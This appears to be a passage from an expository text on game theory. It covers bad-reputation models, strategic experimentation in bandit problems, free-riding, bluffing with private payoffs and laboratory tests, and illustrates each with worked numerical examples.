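In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the features that produce this result. Customers can decline to take part, and then nobody sees what the long-run player would have done. Any behaviour that would attract customers sometimes produces an outcome that looks like the work of a bad type, as when an honest mechanic replaces an engine. The long-run player can make that outcome less likely by doing something customers don't want, such as an unnecessary tune-up.

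Ely and colleagues show that the mechanic can build a reputation for being committed to honesty only if customers think such a mechanic sufficiently likely from the start. When all committed types are rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones for this to work. A small chance that a mechanic is committed to honesty doesn't remove an ordinary mechanic's wish to show that she isn't bad, and this wish drives customers away. In the product-choice game, by contrast, a one-in-a-million chance of the right type can be enough.

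It also doesn't help much if motorists find out later whether the repair was right. According to Ely and colleagues, the problem persists unless this information is perfectly accurate.

### A patient customer and a strategic arm

*(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) gives the customer a true bandit problem. He lives forever, discounts the future and chooses each period between a safe arm and a risky one. Another player controls what the risky arm produces, and she wants him to choose it as often as possible. In one application, a reader decides whether to visit a website of unknown quality.

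Suppose a reader's payoff falls by 0.1 with each visit, rises by 1 if he reads a true story and falls by 2 if he reads a false one. In each period, a good site has a solid story with probability 0.3, a doubtful story with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing to report. A doubtful story is true with probability 0.2. A bad site never has a real story, but it can make one up. The owner earns 1 per visit, and publishing is free.

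The reader would like a good site to publish only its solid stories, since he loses 1.4 on average from a doubtful one. He would then gain 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per visit. At δ = 0.75, a site he knew to be good would be worth 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 to him in total. The owner would have no reason to refuse, because he would keep visiting no matter what she published.

If the reader isn't sure that the site is good, consider a visit that will be his last unless he sees a true story. The owner of a good site now publishes doubtful stories too, since a false one costs her nothing that silence wouldn't. She produces a true story with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is worth 1 today and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in future visits. She produces a false one with probability 0.24. Even if the reader is almost certain that the site is good, he expects at most

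0.36 × 1.6 − 0.24 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.004.

He therefore doesn't make this visit. The visit before it then becomes the last chance, and the same reasoning applies.

Deb and colleagues prove that a patient reader can't avoid a last chance by letting his confidence decline so slowly that it never reaches the point where he gives up, because true stories would eventually become too rare to make his visits worthwhile. They assume that the relationship does not end completely as soon as the owner first proves that her site is good. Under this assumption, the reader never visits, whether he thinks the site is good with probability 0.5 or 0.999.

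If the site were an ordinary arm that published only solid stories when it was good, the reader would try it at any probability above 0.21. One visit would reduce his payoff by 0.1 but, if the site were good, would reveal this with probability 0.3, for a gain of 1.6. The strategic owner has access to the same stories, and the reader would visit if he could trust her to hold back just two doubtful stories in a hundred. But on a last-chance visit she has too much to lose by holding back any.

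This result depends on the reader's patience but not the owner's. At δ = 0.9, a site he knows to be good is worth 2, and the last-chance visit is worthwhile if he puts the probability that the site is good above 0.19. The failure therefore affects customers who are patient enough to care about learning but too impatient to tolerate bad stories while they learn.

### Ending the relationship on purpose

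Deb and colleagues find that trade can survive if both sides agree to waste some of its benefits. Suppose the reader initially thinks the site is good with probability 0.9, and he plans to visit nine times and then leave, whatever he has seen. The owner can't gain another visit by publishing a doubtful story, so she is content to publish only solid ones. Even if he sees no true story in the first eight visits, he thinks the site is good with probability 0.34, just enough to justify the ninth. The drawback is that he leaves even if the site has proved itself good.

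Deb and colleagues use this to defend term limits. A politician who hopes for re-election may gamble on risky policies to prove her ability, and she has less reason to do so if even successful politicians must leave. In this model, term limits improve policy because they remove good people from office, which is what critics object to. Subscriptions can have a similar effect on a website, since an owner who has already been paid for several visits doesn't have to earn each one separately.

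Bonuses don't solve the problem. A bonus for a true story gives the owner more reason to publish doubtful stories, and a reader who is about to leave has no reason to keep a promise to pay her for not publishing them. Making her compensate the reader for false stories would work, because she would then bear the losses they cause.

### Reputations that run out of time

A seller's business may also close before she has built a reputation. Suppose she cares equally about all future weeks but, in normal times, has a 1 per cent chance of closing each week. The basic product then earns her an average of 100 in total. If customers refuse her better product for six weeks before they start to buy, and the risk of closure stays at 1 per cent, she can expect almost 200. But if the risk is 20 per cent in each week without income, she has only a 0.26 probability of surviving all six and can expect 52.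 Building a reputation pays only if the risk in those weeks is below 11 per cent. More patience can't help, since she already gives every week the same weight.

In Luo's *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2025), the players' actions determine the chance that the game ends for good. The long-run player may be ordinary or committed, and everyone can see what she does. In the standard theory, a patient enough player can accept early losses because they are negligible relative to her future payoffs. This argument fails when the losses themselves shorten her future. Luo shows that she may then get an arbitrarily low payoff in equilibrium.

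Luo finds two conditions that together restore the Stackelberg payoff. First, the long-run player must be likely enough to survive that she would be willing to keep playing the Stackelberg action in some equilibrium. Second, the equilibrium must be *Markov*, meaning that short-run players act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about her type. Under both conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which she always plays the Stackelberg action, as a committed player would.

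The condition on beliefs excludes equilibria in which resisting brings no reward. If later opponents will treat the long-run player no better for having resisted, she gives in at once and probably leaves the game. Opponents must also be unsure of her type, because if everyone knew she was ordinary, no Markov equilibrium would give her the Stackelberg payoff.

Luo applies this to a chain store that may lose its market for good when it accommodates a rival. In the Markov equilibrium, the owner gets her Stackelberg payoff. Without the restriction on beliefs, she may get no more than her minmax payoff, because rivals can respond to details of the past that don't affect their profits. Without the risk of losing the market, a small chance that she was tough deterred nearly all rivals.

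## Several experimenters who watch one another

Ana would not have had to sell a good lamp at a loss if another seller had tried one in the town first. If two sellers are in her position and can see each other's results, each would prefer the other to go first, because both learn from a trial but only the seller who makes it bears any loss. Economists call it *strategic experimentation* when several players try out similar arms and learn from one another's trials.

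The Gittins index no longer gives a player's optimal strategy, because the risky arm is now restless. Her belief about it can change while she uses the safe arm, since someone else may be trying the risky one. How fast her belief changes depends on the other players' plans, which in turn depend on what they expect her to do.

### When one success settles the question

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) introduced the model that most later work uses. One of its examples is oil exploration. Suppose two companies each earn 1 a year from an old field and can drill in a new region instead. The region is either rich for both or barren for both. If it is rich, a company drilling there makes finds at random times, once every ten years on average, and each find is worth 20, so drilling earns an average of 2 a year. If it is barren, nobody ever finds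 anything. Each company sees where the other drills and what it finds, so they always hold the same belief p that the region is rich.

The first find proves that the region is rich, and both companies then drill there for good. Until then, every month without a find makes them more pessimistic. If K companies are drilling and finds in a rich region arrive at a rate of λ a year per company, p falls at the rate

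Kλp(1 − p).

The odds that the region is barren therefore depend only on the total amount of drilling, whoever does it. With λ = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the odds reach 2 to 1 after 6.9 company-years without a find and 3 to 1 after 11.

Time is continuous, so a discount rate r replaces the discount factor, and a payoff t years away has the weight e^(−rt). Let r be 10 per cent a year, the same as λ. A company that cared only about current income would drill only if 2p were above 1, so it would stop at p = 1/2. A patient company also values what it might learn. Drilling longer costs 1 − 2p a year in lost income, but produces a find with probability 0.1p per year. A find raises income by 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10, so the expected gain from finds is p a year. The company stops when this gain equals the lost income, 1 − 2p = p, which happens at p = 1/3.

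If two companies maximise their joint income, a find by either is worth 10 to both. They stop when 1 − 2p = 2p, at p = 1/4. In general, N cooperating players with a safe payoff s and a good-arm payoff g stop at

p = rs / [(r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs].

### What free-riding costs

When each company acts in its own interest, it ignores the value of its drilling to the others. Keller and colleagues first look for equilibria in which each company's effort depends only on the current belief. Only one of these equilibria is symmetric, and in it all drilling stops when the belief falls to 1/3, however many companies there are. Near that point, a company can expect no more free information from the others, so it makes the same calculation as a company drilling alone.

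The companies also drill too slowly before they reach that point. In the example, both drill at full effort only while p is above 0.456. Below that, they divide their effort between the two fields. At p = 0.4 the Gittins index of drilling is 1.14, more than the old field pays, so a lone company would put all its effort into drilling. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company puts in only 14 per cent. Together they explore more slowly than a lone company would, and p keeps falling towards 1/3 but never reaches it.

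The table compares outcomes when p starts at 1/2. A company that never drilled would earn 1 a year.

| | Drilling stops at | Chance of giving up on a rich region | Average payoff per company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company alone | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| Two companies, symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.147 |
| Two companies, swapping roles once | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.167 |
| Two companies cooperating | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.192 |

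A second company therefore reduces the risk of missing a rich region only if the two cooperate. In the symmetric equilibrium, the companies get only a third of the possible gain from having a partner.

The companies do better on average if they take turns. In the third row's equilibrium, both drill until p falls to 0.458. The first company then drills alone until p reaches 0.436, and the second drills alone until p reaches 1/3. The first company averages 1.190, almost as much as under full cooperation. The second averages 1.143, slightly less than in the symmetric equilibrium but more than it would earn alone.

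Keller and colleagues prove that one company can't do all the solo drilling in equilibrium. The company that waited would expect a higher payoff than the one that drilled. A player with better prospects loses more from delay, so at slightly higher beliefs the waiting company would want to drill whatever the other did. The other would then prefer to wait, reversing their roles. Companies that swap more often share the burden more evenly and explore faster. If they swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, they can continue to a belief just above 1/4, because neither ever has a last turn. They still drill more slowly than cooperating companies would.

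A fixed division of roles is possible if the players differ enough. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players with different safe payoffs. They find that an equilibrium in which each player has a single stopping point exists if and only if these payoffs differ enough. The player with the better safe option then experiments less. Das, Klein and Schmid suggest that this is one reason innovations often come from startups rather than established market leaders.

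Free-riding also does less damage if one player's good news is bad news for the other. Klein (2010), in *Learning and Experimentation in Strategic Bandit Problems*, gives the example of two drug companies, one of which thinks a disease is caused by a virus and the other by a bacterium. Suppose exactly one of them is right and the payoffs are the same as the oil companies'. At least one company always gives its own theory a probability of at least 1/2, which is above the 1/3 at which a company experimenting alone would stop. So somebody always continues, and they eventually find out which theory is right.

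### Encouraging others to experiment

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, identified a second effect, the *encouragement effect*, which works against free-riding. A player may experiment more because others are watching, since a good result would persuade them to experiment too and she could then learn from their trials.

Keller and colleagues explain why the effect is absent from the oil example. It can arise only if a player's trial can make others experiment more later, and if their later trials are useful to her. Only a find would bring the other company back to drilling, but a find proves that the region is rich, so neither company has anything left to learn.

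In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so no single result reveals whether the risky arm is good. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) adds occasional large payoffs, which even a bad arm can produce. In its numerical example with five players, the risky arm pays 1.6 on average if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, while the safe arm pays 1. A lone player would stop experimenting when their belief that the risky arm is good fell to 0.45, and five cooperating players would stop at 0.27. In the symmetric equilibrium, the five stop at 0.40. One large payoff at that point would raise their belief to 0.77, high enough for all of them to experiment but low enough for each to want more evidence. The prospect of encouraging the others therefore keeps each player experimenting below 0.45, but free-riding makes them stop well above the efficient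 threshold of 0.27.

### Punishing those who wait

All these equilibria, apart from the cooperative benchmarks, assume that players respond only to the current belief. If one company stops drilling for a month while another continues, the second doesn't punish the first for stopping. Hörner and colleagues let players respond to past behaviour as well. In the simplest version, everyone experiments at full effort until somebody fails to, and then everyone stops. A player who waits therefore loses the information from others' experiments that made waiting attractive.

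The threat must be credible, and there must be a realistic chance that carrying it out would hurt. Both conditions hold if payoffs fluctuate continuously and the fluctuations are informative. The belief then constantly moves up or down by small amounts, so a player who keeps experimenting may well see it rise, in which case the joint effort continues. If she waits instead, the others stop. They are willing to stop because no player wants to experiment alone below the lone stopping point. Hörner and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, players who can react almost immediately can come as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

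The threat is weaker in the oil example. Suppose the companies plan to drill until just below 1/3, and one of them skips the last month. If the other finds nothing, both stop as planned. If it makes a find, both will drill from then on, and neither will want to stop as a punishment. So the company that skipped loses no future cooperation. In the best equilibrium, both companies drill at full effort until 1/3 and then stop. Each gets an average of 1.177, which captures about three quarters of the possible gain from having a partner, but they still give up on a rich region half the time.

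Between these extremes, occasional successes may be informative but not conclusive. Full efficiency then requires each success to be weak evidence. If a success at the efficient stopping point raises the belief no higher than the point at which a lone player would stop, players can still punish someone who waited, because nobody would want to continue alone.

### When players see actions but not results

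So far, all players have seen one another's results. Companies, however, often know what a competitor is working on but not how well it is going, and they can learn something from whether the competitor continues. In Vieille, Rosenberg and Solan (2007), *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, two players see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, and a player who stops can never return. The paper proves that every equilibrium uses cut-offs, meaning that each player continues as long as her own evidence is good enough. The other player therefore becomes more optimistic when she stays and less optimistic when she leaves.

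In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), players can switch back and forth between arms, which lets them bluff. Two players take turns choosing between a safe arm that pays nothing and a risky arm that costs 1 to try. A bad risky arm never succeeds. Suppose a good one succeeds half the time and a success pays 4, so trying it earns a net 1 on average. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, a lone player stops when her belief that the risky arm is good falls below 1/4.

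Suppose the players start with a belief of 0.375. If results are public and the first trial fails, the belief falls to 0.23 and both players stop. Now suppose results are private but the players try to follow the same plan. The first player makes one trial, and the second waits to see whether she makes another. If she does, he concludes that the first trial succeeded and tries the arm himself.

If her first trial fails, her belief is 0.23. A second trial has three effects on her expected payoff:

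- It loses her 0.54 today.
- It may succeed, after which she would earn 1 in every later period. This possibility is worth 0.46, so the trial would not be worthwhile by itself.
- It misleads the second player into making a trial too. If his succeeds and hers doesn't, she finds out when he repeats it. This is worth another 0.18.

The total is 0.11, so she bluffs. The second player can work this out and therefore can't treat a second trial as proof, so the original plan is not an equilibrium. Renault and colleagues describe this as a new kind of encouragement effect. In Bolton and Harris's version, a player hopes for good news that will draw others in, whereas here she hides bad news to keep them from leaving.

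Privacy also leads to more trials even when nobody bluffs. If the initial belief is 0.34, there is an equilibrium in which each player tries the arm once and stops if the trial fails. The second player goes ahead because he doesn't know that the first trial failed. If results were public, he would know and would not try. A planner would also choose two trials for the pair.

Renault and colleagues prove that if the arm is bad, players with private results make at least as many trials in every Nash equilibrium as they would with public results, though they always stop eventually. In equilibria without random choices, this total is at most two trials below the social optimum and at most twice the optimum, assuming that a player who returns to the safe arm thereby reveals that all her trials have failed. Hiding results can thus lead players to experiment too much instead of too little.

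### Continuing a project to protect a reputation

Whereas the bluffing player wants to raise her partner's opinion of the arm, a manager who continues a doubtful project may want to raise outsiders' opinion of herself. Thomas (2019), in *Experimentation with reputation concerns*, studies a decision-maker who chooses when to stop a project of unknown quality. The decision-maker cares about social welfare and about what the public thinks of her ability, which is correlated with the project's quality. Unlike the worker in the career-concerns model, she has private information, because only she sees news about whether the project will succeed.

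She has two reasons to continue too long. The project may still succeed at the last minute, and stopping damages her reputation because it suggests that the news was bad. Thomas nevertheless finds an equilibrium in which she stops at the efficient time if her concern for reputation is not too strong.

As a simplified example, suppose a manager learns privately that her project has only a 10 per cent chance of success. Another year would cost 5 and success would be worth 20, so continuing loses 3 on average. If stopping now would damage her reputation and she values that loss at 2, she still stops. If she values it at 4, she continues. A moderate concern for reputation therefore doesn't change her decision when the news is bad enough.

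In Thomas's model, the range of reputation concerns that allow efficiency can be as large as we like if the private news is informative enough. Beyond that range, the experimenter may continue the project for too long, and her persistence would then be a poor guide to what she has learned about it.

### Strategic bandits in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the model of Keller and colleagues with 100 students in Sydney. The students played six games in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random times, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. Players could see one another's choices and payoffs. Games ended at random after an average of two minutes.

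In half the groups, all members had the same type of risky arm, so they could learn from each other. In the other half, each member's arm was drawn separately, so the others' results were useless. With these payoffs, a lone player should stop at a belief of 0.23, and a cooperating pair should stop at 0.10. If players respond only to the current belief, theory predicts that some will free-ride at beliefs from just above 0.23 up to about 0.34 in pairs and 0.36 in groups of three.

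| | Pairs, same arm | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, same arm | Threes, separate arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the risky arm in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who stopped at most once and never resumed | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player on the risky arm | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
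| Average points per game | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

All the figures except the points refer to play before the first success that was informative for the player or group. Students who could learn from others experimented less and earned more, as the theory predicts. Eye tracking also showed that they paid more attention to their partners' results.

The experiment suggests that the students did not play the best equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues found. In that equilibrium, everyone experiments at full effort until the lone stopping point, so players who share an arm should switch no more than once and should rarely experiment alone. The students seem to have taken turns instead, as players do in several of the equilibria that Keller and colleagues describe. This is surprising because taking turns requires more coordination than stopping together.

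The evidence for deliberate free-riding is weaker than the first row of the table suggests. Students who shared an arm also experimented less at high beliefs, where theory gives them no reason to wait. In pairs, they spent 68 per cent of their time on the risky arm at those beliefs, compared with 90 per cent for students with separate arms. The gap between the two treatments was significantly wider in the free-riding range for pairs, but not for groups of three. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that students may have meant to free-ride in the right range but misjudged where it began.

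An earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee made the roles easier to work out. It had two players and two periods, and one player was known to give up less by choosing the risky arm, so that player should have experimented first. According to the working paper, *Be My Guinea Pig*, when only one player experimented in the first period, it was the predicted player at least 96 per cent of the time. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), reports that players tended to experiment too little overall, but they anticipated the chance to learn from the other player and took advantage of it.
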